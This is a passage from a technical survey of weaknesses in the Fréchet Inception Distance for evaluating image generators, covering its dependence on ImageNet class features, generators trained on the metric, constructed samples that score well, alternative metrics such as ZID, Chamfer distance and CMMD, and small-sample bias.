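KID, which uses the same features, fell even more than FID, although the program never optimised KID. KID also fell by 88% on faces when computed with a different kernel that responds to every difference between two feature distributions. A better summary of the Inception features wouldn't have prevented the drop, because the weakness is in the features themselves.

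Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then tested how much of the effect comes from the most likely classes. They replaced each image's class probabilities with a list containing a one for each of its $N$ most likely classes and zeros elsewhere. They chose weights that matched the mean and covariance of these lists and computed the ordinary FID. The covariance records which classes tend to occur together, such as a suit and a bow tie.

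FID fell sharply even for small $N$, and levelled off slightly above the value from optimising the features directly. The CLIP distance hardly changed. A control that instead matched classes from the middle of each image's ranking had much less effect. So the few classes that the network ranks highest, and their combinations, account for much of the FID on these datasets.

### Whether the images improved

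Adjusting 250,000 weights to reduce a metric will almost always reduce it, whatever the metric measures. The weights were also fitted to photos from the training set that FID uses as its reference, so part of the 66% drop may come from closely fitting those particular photos. The drop alone is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in FID. The argument depends on whether the images got better, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues checked by looking at them and by using the other networks.

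Randomly drawn samples showed no clear improvement. The 10% of images with the largest weights and the 10% with the smallest both contained realistic portraits and visibly flawed ones in roughly equal proportions, so the weighting hadn't simply removed the failures. If FID measured visible quality, a drop this large should have been obvious in the images.

A page of sample images doesn't show whether the whole collection has the right variety. If 10% of real portraits include seat belts but only 4% of generated ones do, the generator draws them too rarely, and the reweighting corrects this. The fall in FID is therefore partly justified, but it is disproportionate, because getting the accessories right lowers the score by two thirds while the faces stay the same.

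Results from the other networks support this reading, but percentages from different feature spaces are hard to compare. Most of the CLIP distance may come from flaws that all the generated images share. Selecting among the images could not remove those flaws, so a 4% fall might be a large part of the achievable reduction. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues accept that the images may have improved in some minor way, and the small falls in the CLIP and SwAV distances are consistent with that. To address the concern that CLIP is simply insensitive, they compare two generators that differ visibly in quality and find that the CLIP distance differs by about 40%.

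They didn't report the reverse test, which would choose the weights to minimise the CLIP distance and then measure FID. This would show how far selection alone can lower the CLIP distance. If the CLIP distance fell by two thirds while FID barely changed, that would suggest that any pair of networks produces a large fall in the optimised metric and a small one in the other. The original result would then be weaker evidence about Inception in particular.

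In the closest available experiment, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the generator instead of selecting its images. They further trained an ImageNet generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in one network's features, then measured the distance in other networks' features. The CLIP column shows the distance divided by the distance for real validation photos. DINOv2 and MAE were trained without labels, while SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained on images and their captions.

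| Features used for further training | FID | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.3 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.1 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.8 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.2 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.8 |

Training on Inception features cut FID by 76% but the CLIP distance by only 10%, much like the reweighting. In the other rows, where the generator trained on other networks' features, the CLIP distance fell by 32% to 53% while FID got worse. Yang and colleagues judged that those generators drew objects with better structure than the one with the lowest FID. These results make it harder to attribute the small CLIP changes in the reweighting experiment to the metric's insensitivity alone.

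This comparison still doesn't provide the missing test, because none of its generators was trained on CLIP features, and changing a generator can have effects that selecting among its images can't. The images in the Inception row looked better than the original generator's, so the improvement wasn't limited to the score. When the same team optimised the Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher, FID improved from the original 3.31 to 2.09, but the images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

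### Datasets and comparisons at risk

The five datasets in the reweighting experiment all lie at least partly outside ImageNet, but FID's dependence on classes can also matter on ImageNet itself. Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to judge the realism of images from twelve ImageNet generators. FID ranked the generators in the same order as the human ratings, apart from ties and one exception. Adding class labels to ICGAN cut its FID from 15.6 to 7.5, while its human rating went from 32% to 31%. In a direct comparison, people preferred each version half the time.

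The labels may have helped ICGAN reproduce the right mix of ImageNet classes, which would lower FID without making individual images more realistic. A better mix would still be a real gain in variety, which people judging realism wouldn't notice. Judging by the other eleven generators, FID still seems able to rank models well when they differ a lot in quality.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still recommend FID for several purposes, partly on the advice of people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. A high FID is a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, and FID works well for tracking a single training run. When adjusting one model's settings lowers its FID, its images generally improve too. The researchers are more cautious about comparing models with different designs or training methods, because one model may happen to reproduce fringe features better. They suspect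 this happened with Projected FastGAN, which trained with the help of an ImageNet classifier and matched StyleGAN2's FID on faces despite producing more distorted faces.

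## Generators trained on the features that later judge them

A generator can get a low FID because a network similar to Inception-v3 helped to train it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues raise this concern about ImageNet classifiers used in the network that a GAN trains against, in filters that select the training photos, and in the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image. In each case the generator may learn to reproduce fringe features such as seat belts, which lowers FID even if nobody intended it. The researchers tested this on a GAN but only suspect it for filters and samplers.

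### A classifier inside a GAN

In a GAN, the second network, called the discriminator, estimates how likely each image is to be real, and the generator learns to raise that estimate for its own images. Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, put a frozen ImageNet classifier in front of the discriminator, which then receives the classifier's features instead of pixels. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

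$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_r(y)}{p_r(y) + p_g(y)}$$

where $p_r(y)$ and $p_g(y)$ are the densities of the features $y$ among real and generated images. Once the two densities agree, $D^*$ is ½ everywhere and the generator has nothing more to learn from it. So the generator learns to match the distribution of features, which need not be the distribution of images. The discriminator can't penalize a flaw that leaves the features unchanged.

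Sauer and colleagues tried to limit this loss of information. They took features from four layers of the classifier, including early layers that retain most of the image, and mixed them with fixed random weights so that the discriminators couldn't concentrate on a few prominent features. They also used EfficientNet as the classifier, rather than an Inception network, to avoid a strong correlation with FID.

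FID still fell sharply. FastGAN, a generator designed for fast training, scored 12.69 on FFHQ faces with its ordinary discriminator and 3.39 with the new one. StyleGAN2's lowest published FID was 3.62, after three and a half times as many training images. But Sauer and colleagues noticed that some faces from their model, now known as Projected FastGAN, had wrong proportions and artefacts "even at state-of-the-art FID". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues add that in the same paper's human preference study, people judged its faces to be lower in quality and less diverse than StyleGAN2's.

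Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then compared the two generators at roughly equal FID and equal recall. Projected FastGAN distorted faces much more often than StyleGAN2. As mentioned in the previous section, their CLIP distances differ by about 40%. StyleGAN2 has the lower distance, which agrees with the human ratings.

The disagreement between FID and the other evidence has been measured, but its cause is inferred. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that information about ImageNet classes leaked from the discriminator into the generator. But the two models have different generators, and Sauer and colleagues report that FastGAN's generator produces unrealistic images for some random inputs. That could explain the distorted faces, but not why FID didn't penalize them.

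A better test is to keep the generator and change only the pretrained network, as Sauer and colleagues did on photos of churches. The FID was 4.40 with a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet and 3.80 with one trained as part of CLIP, so a generator doesn't need ImageNet features to get a low FID. A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict the FID either, since a small EfficientNet gave 1.65 and a much larger and more accurate network gave 12.38.

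Yang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for a leak. In the further-training experiment from the previous section, they also trained their generator, pMF-B, on the features of the ImageNet classifier ConvNeXt. FID halved to 1.64, although the training didn't use Inception, while the CLIP distance fell by only 16%. Training on DINOv2 features cut the CLIP distance twice as much but made FID worse.

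Yang and colleagues also divide each distance by the distance for real validation photos and average this ratio over six networks. The ConvNeXt and DINOv2 versions average 8.46 and 8.47, although their FIDs differ by a factor of three. This suggests that a classifier in the training loss can lower FID without a matching gain in the six-network average. The class labels may not be responsible, because ConvNeXt is also a convolutional network, as Inception is, and DINOv2 isn't.

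### Training on FID itself

Researchers can also put FID directly into the loss. The main obstacle used to be the matrix square root, which took about ten seconds per training step. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, found a shortcut for small batches. Put the centred features of $n$ generated images into the columns of a matrix $A$, scaled so that $C_g = AA^{\top}$. The product $C_r C_g$ then has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the much smaller $n \times n$ matrix $A^{\top} C_r A$, so

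$$\mathrm{Tr}\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{\lambda_i\big(A^{\top} C_r A\big)}$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. With 128 images per batch, the time to compute FID fell from 12 seconds to 0.23.

Adding FID to the ordinary loss of three GANs lowered their FID on held-out photos from 21.8 to 11.5 for CIFAR-10, from 15.7 to 11.0 for CelebA and from 129 to 98 for ImageNet. Each GAN was trained three times.

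To find out whether the images improved, they removed the discriminator from a pretrained BigGAN, trained the generator on FID alone and tracked changes in 64 of its images. A bird without a beak grew something like a beak, and dogs without heads gained ears, eyes or a head, but some dogs ended up with two heads.

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj's explanation is that FID compares averages over many images. Suppose one feature counts heads, and real dog photos contain 0.9 heads on average but generated ones only 0.8. The squared difference adds 0.01 to FID. The generator can remove this penalty by adding heads to any of its dogs, including those that already have one.

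An ordinary discriminator seems to prevent some of this damage. When Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed it from the CIFAR-10 model after 1,000 steps and continued to train on FID, the images developed unrealistic artefacts. The same happened with Glow, a generator that has no discriminator. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj ask researchers to state when a model was trained on FID.

Small batches don't work for every generator. When Yang and colleagues computed FID from batches of 1,024 images, training made pMF-B worse, from 3.31 to 3.84. They solved this by keeping running averages of the mean $m$ and of the second moment $S$, the average of $ff^{\top}$ over the generated features $f$:

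$$m \leftarrow 0.999\,m + 0.001\,m_{\text{batch}}, \qquad S \leftarrow 0.999\,S + 0.001\,S_{\text{batch}}$$

The covariance is then $S - mm^{\top}$. The running averages include statistics from many earlier images, but each training step adjusts the generator only through the current batch.

The table shows the results for two large ImageNet generators. pMF-H makes an image in a single pass through the network. JiT-H originally takes 50 steps, and the training converts it to a single-pass generator. Real validation photos score 1 in the last column.

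| Generator | Networks in the training loss | FID | Average ratio over six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | none (original) | 2.29 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H | Inception | 0.72 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H | SigLIP, Inception, MAE | 0.77 | 1.89 |
| JiT-H | none (original, 50 steps) | 1.97 | 7.66 |
| JiT-H | Inception | 0.72 | 10.18 |
| JiT-H | SigLIP, Inception, MAE | 0.75 | 2.65 |

Real validation photos have an FID of 1.68, and all four trained versions score better. The two versions trained on Inception alone both have an FID of 0.72, although one has twice the average ratio of the other. For JiT-H, FID improved by almost two thirds while the average ratio got worse. The ratio may have worsened partly because the model went from 50 steps to one, a change that makes an untrained JiT model useless. But someone who saw only the FIDs would conclude that the one-step version was far better than the original.

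In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid this complication by comparing two stages of the same run. They trained a smaller JiT model on Inception features, and between steps 50,000 and 75,000 its Inception distance fell by 29.4% while its CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. They call this "Fréchet hacking". The Inception Score can also improve while another measure worsens. In the deliberately extreme run mentioned in the previous section, Yang and colleagues reached an IS of 660, while the average ratio rose from 13.7 to 50.7.

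Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who compared grids of nine images. In all three families of generators, people preferred the further-trained model to the original. The further-trained models had all trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features together, so the votes don't show whether people would also prefer a model trained on Inception features alone.

The method is already spreading beyond everyday photos: *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) applies it to medical images.

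### Changing the pixels or the sampler

Reweighting a generator's existing images, as the previous section described, or adding noise to them can lower FID without any change to the generator. Gao and colleagues froze pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, yet FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. In *What FID Hides* (2026), Chen produced images of pure visual noise that had a better FID than real photos. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022), Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues had already studied small pixel changes that shift IS and FID. Chen credits them with R-FID, a variant meant to be more robust.

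Diffusion models can also be tuned to the metric through sampler settings, such as the number of steps and the strength of guidance. Watson and colleagues (2022) tuned samplers for an Inception-based metric, which led Kynkäänniemi and colleagues to suspect a leak through the sampler. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) cites a more recent experiment in which tuning a sampler to minimize FID resulted in the worst individual image quality.

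Lee and Kim investigated a related conflict in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from captions. They compared its images with COCO, a collection of captioned photos. Raising the number of steps from 15 to 50 improved the images according to ImageReward, a network that scores single images, but also raised FID. A researcher who used FID to choose the number of steps would therefore choose too few, judged by ImageReward.

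To find the cause, they split FID into contributions from perpendicular directions in feature space. One of the 2,048 directions accounted for two thirds of the increase. It runs from cluttered scenes to simple images of a single subject. With more steps, the generated images moved further towards the simple end, away from COCO.

FID partly reflects a real difference here, since the generated images are less cluttered than the reference photos. A score for single images can't measure that difference. Using a different network might not resolve the conflict, because Lee and Kim found that simplicity of composition was also the largest component of the DINOv2 distance.

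### Does the problem move to DINOv2?

Researchers increasingly use DINOv2 both to train generators and to evaluate them. REPA (representation alignment), described in *Align & Invert* (2025), aligns a diffusion model's internal representations with DINOv2's features. Representation autoencoders go further by letting the generator work directly in a pretrained network's feature space, with a decoder to turn the features into pixels. *VFM-VAE* (2025) discusses a related design, an image compressor aligned with the large version of DINOv2. For evaluation, *GPIC* (2026), a new image collection for training generators, uses FD-DINOv2 with a large DINOv2 model by default. A generator could therefore be trained and evaluated with the same network or a closely related one.

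Training a generator directly on a Fréchet distance shifts the problem to the feature extractor used in training. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on the DINOv2 distance, that distance fell by 79%, but the MAE distance fell by only 21% and the ConvNeXt distance rose by 11%. The MAE distance has the same weakness. After training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, pMF-H had an MAE distance about a third of that of real validation photos, but people still preferred the real photos.

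Alignment is less direct, because REPA doesn't optimise a Fréchet distance. Yang and colleagues evaluated SiT, a diffusion model, trained with and without REPA. The table gives each distance as a multiple of the distance for real validation photos.

| Network used for scoring | SiT | SiT with REPA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 7.89 | 4.27 | −46% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.02 | 1.22 | −40% |
| SigLIP | 16.14 | 9.87 | −39% |
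| Inception | 1.26 | 0.85 | −33% |
| MAE | 5.62 | 3.85 | −31% |
| CLIP | 17.69 | 12.65 | −28% |

The distance fell most with DINOv2, as expected if alignment biases the metric. But it also fell by 28% to 40% with networks that REPA didn't use, so most of the gain is probably real. The models used different guidance settings, which may explain some of the differences between rows.

Even a modest bias could matter when two generators are close. RAE-XL, which uses a representation autoencoder, beats the generator BAR-L on the DINOv2 ratio, 2.11 to 3.29, but loses to it on Inception, ConvNeXt and CLIP. RAE-XL also wins on SigLIP and MAE, so its lead on DINOv2 may not come from its training. One could test this by repeating the comparison that exposed the problem with Projected FastGAN, matching an aligned and an unaligned generator on DINOv2 distance and asking people which images look better.

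### Gains that carry over to other networks

There is good evidence that training on pretrained features also makes the images better. Besides the human votes, Gao and colleagues checked the models trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE with ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used in training. The average ratio in those three networks fell from 6.09 to 2.69 for pMF-H and from 9.07 to 4.44 for JiT-H. A generator that had only learned to exploit its training networks wouldn't improve this much in others.

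How the pretrained network is used also matters. *Align & Invert* compares two ways of using DINOv2 to restore damaged images. Aligning the diffusion model's internal representations with DINOv2's gave better perceptual quality than matching the DINOv2 features of the output image.

Gao and colleagues try to keep the benefits and reduce the hacking by adding a network that continues to learn. Training alternates between updating this network to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images and updating the generator to reduce it. Scaling up the network's features would also increase the distance, since multiplying them by $c$ multiplies it by $c^2$. To prevent this, they rescale the features so that those of real images always have roughly unit variance and no correlations. For JiT-H, adding the network lowered the average ratio in the three unused networks further, from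 4.44 to 2.93, while FID barely changed.

The added network worked best when it started as a copy of Inception. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from keeping a network fixed during training, not from Inception's design.

An average over many networks can still overstate a generator's quality if some of them were used to train it. After training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, the ratio for JiT-H fell by 65% when averaged over all six networks, but by 51% when averaged over the three not used in training.

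## What is lost when features are reduced to a mean and a covariance

FID discards information in two steps. Inception-v3 reduces each image to 2,048 features, and the formula then reduces the features of each image set to a mean and a covariance. If the real and generated features have the same mean and covariance, FID is zero, even if their distributions differ in other ways.

This problem is separate from the objection that FID is invalid because Inception features aren't Gaussian, though the two are often confused. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam et al., 2024) raises both. The features are not Gaussian, but that alone doesn't make the score meaningless.

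### Different distributions with an FID of zero

The squared Fréchet distance, the smallest average squared gap between paired real and generated values, is defined for all distributions with finite variances. For Gaussians, the FID formula gives exactly this minimum. For other distributions it gives a lower bound, which is easy to check with one feature. For any pairing of real values $x$ with generated values $y$,

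$$\mathbb{E}(x-y)^2 = (m_r-m_g)^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$$

The covariance can't exceed $\sigma_r\sigma_g$, so the average squared gap is at least $(m_r-m_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, which is the one-feature FID. The same bound holds for many features. With unlimited images, FID can therefore be smaller than the true distance but not larger.

An example from Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, shows how much it can understate. Let every real feature follow a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let every generated feature be uniform between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$. The uniform distribution also has mean 0, and its variance is

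$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{3}}\int_{-\sqrt{3}}^{\sqrt{3}} x^2\,dx = 1$$

If the features are independent, the two covariances are identical as well, so FID is zero. Yet about 8% of the Gaussian values lie outside the range of the uniform ones. The best pairing of Gaussian and uniform values leaves an average squared gap of $2 - 2\sqrt{3/\pi}$, or about 0.046, per feature, so the true squared distance over 2,048 features is about 93. KID is also zero, because its cubic kernel only detects differences in averages of products of up to three features, and these averages also match.

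Chen proves that for every distribution with some variation, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. This can be a Gaussian if the original features aren't Gaussian, or a finite set of points placed symmetrically around the mean if they are. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that needs only two points for each independent direction of variation. A generator that produced just 4,096 distinct feature vectors in the right proportions could therefore have an FID of exactly zero. However, some of those vectors may be impossible for any image to produce, because Inception features are never negative.

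### Inception features are not Gaussian

Inception features can't be negative, so they can't be exactly Gaussian, because a Gaussian has a tail in both directions. Jayasumana and colleagues expect a larger departure from a Gaussian, because the network's last layer separates the features into 1,000 ImageNet classes fairly well using one weighted sum per class. This suggests that features of ImageNet photos should form many clusters, whereas a Gaussian has only one.

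Three tests on the Inception features of 30,000 COCO photos rejected a Gaussian distribution, each with a p-value of virtually zero. Mardia's two tests check whether the skewness and the heaviness of the tails match those of a Gaussian, and the Henze–Zirkler test compares the overall shape. CLIP features of the same photos also failed the tests.

With 30,000 photos, normality tests can reject a Gaussian distribution even when the features depart from it only slightly, so the p-values don't indicate the size of the departure. The departure also isn't a problem for FID if the generated features have the same non-Gaussian shape as the real ones, because FID misses a difference only when the two distributions have the same mean and covariance but different shapes.

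Jayasumana and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional example that compared a round Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians that initially coincided with it. They moved the four Gaussians apart in steps while keeping the mixture's overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet formula gave zero at every step, while a kernel distance rose from 0 to 244.9. The example proves that the Fréchet distance can miss a difference between distributions, but it doesn't show how often generators cause this failure.

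### Noise images with a better FID than photos

Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 × 64 pixels, and adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of 512 ImageNet photos. The images were still unrecognisable, but their FID, where lower is better, was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a second set of real photos.

The table lists this experiment alongside Chen's larger tests, which use constructed lists of features instead of images. Tiny-ImageNet is a 200-class version of ImageNet.

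| Constructed set | Size of each set | FID, constructed | FID, other real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images, ImageNet | 512 | 24.7 | 58.6 |
| Noise images, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 31.1 | 76.0 |
| Features fitted to the reference sample, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 0.003 | 19.5 |
| Features fitted to the reference sample, Tiny-ImageNet | 2,500 | 0.002 | 25.9 |
| Features drawn independently, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
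| Features drawn independently, CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

Most of the 58.6 distance between the two photo sets is finite-sample bias. Both sets are real ImageNet photos, so with unlimited images their distance should be about zero. But 512 images can vary in at most 511 of the 2,048 directions, and two small sets will vary in different directions. The noise images avoided much of this bias because Chen fitted them to the same photos used as the reference. The result therefore doesn't mean that noise would score better than photos in an ordinary evaluation with 50,000 images.

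With 2,500 images, the covariance can cover all 2,048 directions. Chen built features that form two clusters but have exactly the same mean and covariance as the reference sample, so the FID formula gives almost zero. Other real photos can't match the sample this exactly, so comparing their FID with that of the built features is still unequal.

The last two rows are a fairer test because neither the real nor the constructed features are fitted to the reference sample. Chen fixed a two-cluster distribution whose mean and covariance match those of real CIFAR-10 features, then drew samples from it independently of the reference sample. At both sample sizes, these samples had almost the same FID as real photos, so FID didn't favour the constructed features but couldn't distinguish them from real ones. Using more images reduced the bias but didn't make the two easier to tell apart.

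Chen rules out the network as the only cause of the failure to separate noise images from photos. If Inception-v3 gave both the same distribution of features, no formula applied to those features could separate them. But ZID, a new diagnostic that uses the same features, scored the noise images at 17.2 and the other real photos at 0.86, where higher means a larger difference. KID was practically zero for both sets.

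### ZID and Chamfer distance

ZID pools the real and generated images, measures the similarity of every pair, and compares how similar the images are within each set. If the generated images vary too little, they are unusually similar to each other, while the real ones tend to be less similar than expected. Chen (2026), in *Cursive*, explains that these two deviations can cancel in a metric that adds them, as KID does when the two sets are equally large. ZID also records their difference.

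It does this with three measures of similarity, which gives six numbers. Each number is scaled by how much it varies when the labels "real" and "generated" are assigned at random, and a single score combines them so that one strong signal is enough to raise it. Random relabelling also provides a p-value for whether the two sets differ. The sign of the differences can show whether the generated images vary too much or too little, which FID can't do. For example, if a single feature has the same mean in both sets and a standard deviation of 1 in real images, standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 in generated images both give an FID of 0.25.

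Chen tested ZID on CIFAR-10 features, reduced to 128 dimensions, with 200 images per set. For eight kinds of damage, the test was whether a metric ranks severe damage as worse than mild damage:

| Damage | FID correct | KID correct | ZID correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean, changed correlations or added noise | 98–100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Loss of variety | 27% | 64% | 100% |
| Four changes that keep the mean and covariance | 45–55% | 48–61% | 83–100% |

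FID's 27% for loss of variety is below the 50% that guessing would give. This is probably another effect of the small samples, since a less varied set also has less sampling error. With enough images, FID should rise when variety is lost, because the loss changes the covariance.

The advantage was smaller on real generators. When Chen used stronger truncation to make StyleGAN2's faces more alike, FID, KID and ZID all got worse and ranked the settings in the same order. For DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, all three were best at the same guidance setting. ZID also indicated that the images varied too much with less guidance and too little with more. ZID scores also depend on the number of images, so they are comparable only between sets of the same size.

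Vashist and colleagues propose a simpler alternative based on distances between individual images. With features $f(x_i)$ for $N$ real images and $f(y_j)$ for $M$ generated ones, they compute

$$\text{Chamfer-Fidelity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\min_i \|f(y_j)-f(x_i)\|$$

$$\text{Chamfer-Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_j \|f(x_i)-f(y_j)\|$$

Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one, and coverage is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. Precision and recall also measure realism and variety separately, but they depend only on whether an image falls within a certain range. When Vashist and colleagues added increasing noise to compressed photos, precision stayed at 1.00, while Chamfer-Fidelity rose from 31.4 to 35.0.

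In a comparison of ImageNet generators, DiT-XL/2 and the GAN StyleGAN-XL have similar FIDs, 1.92 and 2.09, but DiT-XL/2 is much better on Chamfer-Fidelity (58.0 against 76.2) and Chamfer-Coverage (53.9 against 62.6). These Chamfer distances use DINOv2 features, so the disagreement with FID may come from the change of feature extractor. FD-DINOv2, which applies the Fréchet formula to DINOv2 features, is also much better for DiT-XL/2, at 109 against 318.

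FD-DINOv2 and the Chamfer distances rank some closer pairs of models differently. FD-DINOv2 ranks the one-step generator Priming-L ahead of DiT-XL/2, 88 to 109, while both Chamfer distances rank DiT-XL/2 ahead. However, DiT-XL/2 leads in coverage by only 53.91 to 54.09, and the two kinds of metric also scale the features differently.

Chamfer distance, however, depends little on how often each kind of image appears. Vashist and colleagues took 50,000 real ImageNet photos and raised the combined share of 100 classes from 10% to 50%. FID rose from 0.76 to 7.72, but Chamfer-Coverage rose only from 10.09 to 10.26. Chamfer-Coverage would therefore barely penalize a generator that produces some classes five times too often. A generator that copies real photos from the reference set would also get a perfect Chamfer-Fidelity score.

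### Do real generators exploit the gap?

Ordinary training doesn't target the mean and covariance of Inception features, so there is no obvious reason for a generator to match them while getting the rest of the distribution wrong. In an ordinary training run by Berthet and colleagues, FID closely tracked MIND, a distance that isn't limited to means and covariances. But when they deliberately attacked FID by making pixel changes too small to see to 4,096 copies of one image, it fell to 11.2% of its original value.

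The generators that Yang and colleagues trained directly on the mean and covariance of features are the most likely to exploit the gap. Their best FID was 0.72. Vashist and colleagues measured 0.85 for 50,000 randomly chosen ImageNet training photos, though they may have used different software from Yang and colleagues. By this measure, the best generator matches the mean and covariance of Inception features about as well as a random sample of real photos does.

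FID therefore has almost nothing left to measure in these generators, yet people in Yang and colleagues' study still preferred real photos. The remaining flaws could lie in the shape of the Inception feature distribution, which FID's formula does not capture, or in details that Inception-v3 itself discards.

Vashist and colleagues evaluated several of these generators with 100,000 images each, which probably explains why the FIDs are lower than before. The last three columns use DINOv2 features.

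| Generator | Networks in the training loss | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-H | none (original) | 1.97 | 111 | 59.9 | 53.8 |
| pMF-H | Inception | 0.39 | 68 | 57.5 | 52.9 |
| pMF-H | SigLIP, Inception, MAE | 0.43 | 36 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| JiT-H | none (original) | 1.65 | 80 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
| JiT-H | Inception | 0.39 | 124 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| JiT-H | SigLIP, Inception, MAE | 0.43 | 52 | 52.8 | 52.5 |

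Within each family, FD-DINOv2 and both Chamfer distances rank the three versions in the same order, while FID ranks them differently. For these generators, changing the network affects the ranking, but replacing the mean and covariance with individual distances doesn't. This suggests that the network is the bigger problem in practice.

Two earlier results also support this. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reweighted portraits to lower FID, a kernel distance that responds to every difference between the Inception feature distributions also fell, so the distributions had apparently become closer in more than their mean and covariance. Gao and colleagues kept the Fréchet formula and improved their generators by adding features that adapt during training. Computing such a kernel distance on the Inception features of the generators in the table would be a more direct test.

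Changing the network doesn't solve this problem, because Chen's proof applies to any features. Chen fitted a Gaussian to the features of 2,500 real CIFAR-10 photos, extracted with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. The Fréchet distance from these features was 33.9 for draws from the Gaussian and 76.5 for other real photos. As with the noise images, the lower value is probably due to the fitting, but the formula clearly didn't penalize the draws for lacking the shape of the real distribution.

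Using a different network can reveal a difference that the mean and covariance of the original features miss. In the example with Gaussian and uniform features, suppose a network also outputs the square of each feature. The squares have the same mean but different variances, 2 and 0.8, so each adds 0.27 to the Fréchet distance. Other distributions would still differ while having the same mean and covariance, even with the squares included. Detecting every difference requires a distance that is zero only for identical distributions, such as the maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel. Jayasumana and colleagues use this distance on CLIP features in their proposed metric, CMMD.

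## Why small samples shift both scores

Measuring the exact mean and covariance of a generator's features would take unlimited images, so researchers have to estimate them from a finite sample. Using a finite sample biases FID upward and the Inception Score downward, so a small sample makes a generator look worse on both.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored two StyleGAN2 generators at several sample sizes. Each value in the table is the average of ten evaluations.

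| Real + generated images | FID, FFHQ faces | FID, cats |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 + 5,000 | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 + 10,000 | 8.31 | 12.42 |
| 50,000 + 50,000 | 5.30 | 8.25 |
| all + 50,000 | 5.14 | 7.83 |

FID more than doubled for the same generators when the sets shrank from 50,000 images to 5,000. Repeated evaluations at the same size had a standard deviation of at most 0.13, so random variation can't explain the difference.

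### How a perfect generator gets a positive FID

In the simplest case, the real images have $d$ uncorrelated Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a researcher knows these values exactly and the generator is perfect, so its true FID is zero. The researcher draws $n$ generated images and computes FID from their sample mean and covariance. Because FID can't be negative, sampling error in either direction raises it above zero.

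The sample mean of each feature differs from 0 by chance, and the squared difference averages $1/n$. Over all $d$ features, the means add $d/n$ to the expected FID.

The covariance part is much larger. With an identity matrix as the reference covariance, the trace term becomes

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(I + \hat{C} - 2\hat{C}^{1/2}\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(1-\sqrt{\lambda_i}\big)^2$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the sample covariance and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues, the variances along its main perpendicular directions. With unlimited images they would all equal 1. Write $\lambda_i = 1 + h_i$, where $h_i$ is a small error. Then $(1-\sqrt{1+h_i})^2$ is approximately $h_i^2/4$.

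The sum of the $h_i^2$ equals the sum of the squared errors in all $d^2$ entries of the covariance table. Each of the $d(d-1)$ off-diagonal entries has an average squared error of about $1/n$, and each of the $d$ diagonal entries has about $2/n$. These add up to $d(d+1)/n$, and dividing by 4 gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}] \approx \frac{d(d+1)}{4n} + \frac{d}{n}$$

With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, errors in the estimated covariance add 20.98 to the expected FID, and errors in the means add 0.04. A perfect generator would therefore score about 21 instead of 0, and lowering its expected score to 1 would take about 1.05 million images. The bias is so large because the covariance matrix has millions of entries. The error in each entry is small, but the formula adds up all the squared errors.

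A simulation by Chen and colleagues agrees with this calculation. They drew 100,000 samples with 5,000 uncorrelated Gaussian features, whose variance differed slightly from the reference so that the true distance was 5. The plug-in estimates averaged 37.86, a bias of about 32.9. The formula, adapted to those variances, gives a bias of about 32.7. The standard deviation across 50 repetitions was only 0.014, so the estimates were consistently more than seven times the true distance.

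### The bias with real features

Inception features have much smaller and very unequal variances, and many of them are correlated, so their actual bias is far below 21. But it still shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Chong and Forsyth explain why with a Taylor expansion. FID is a curved function of averages over images. The errors in those averages are zero on average, so the first-order term disappears, but their squares are not, and their expected size is proportional to $1/n$. Hence

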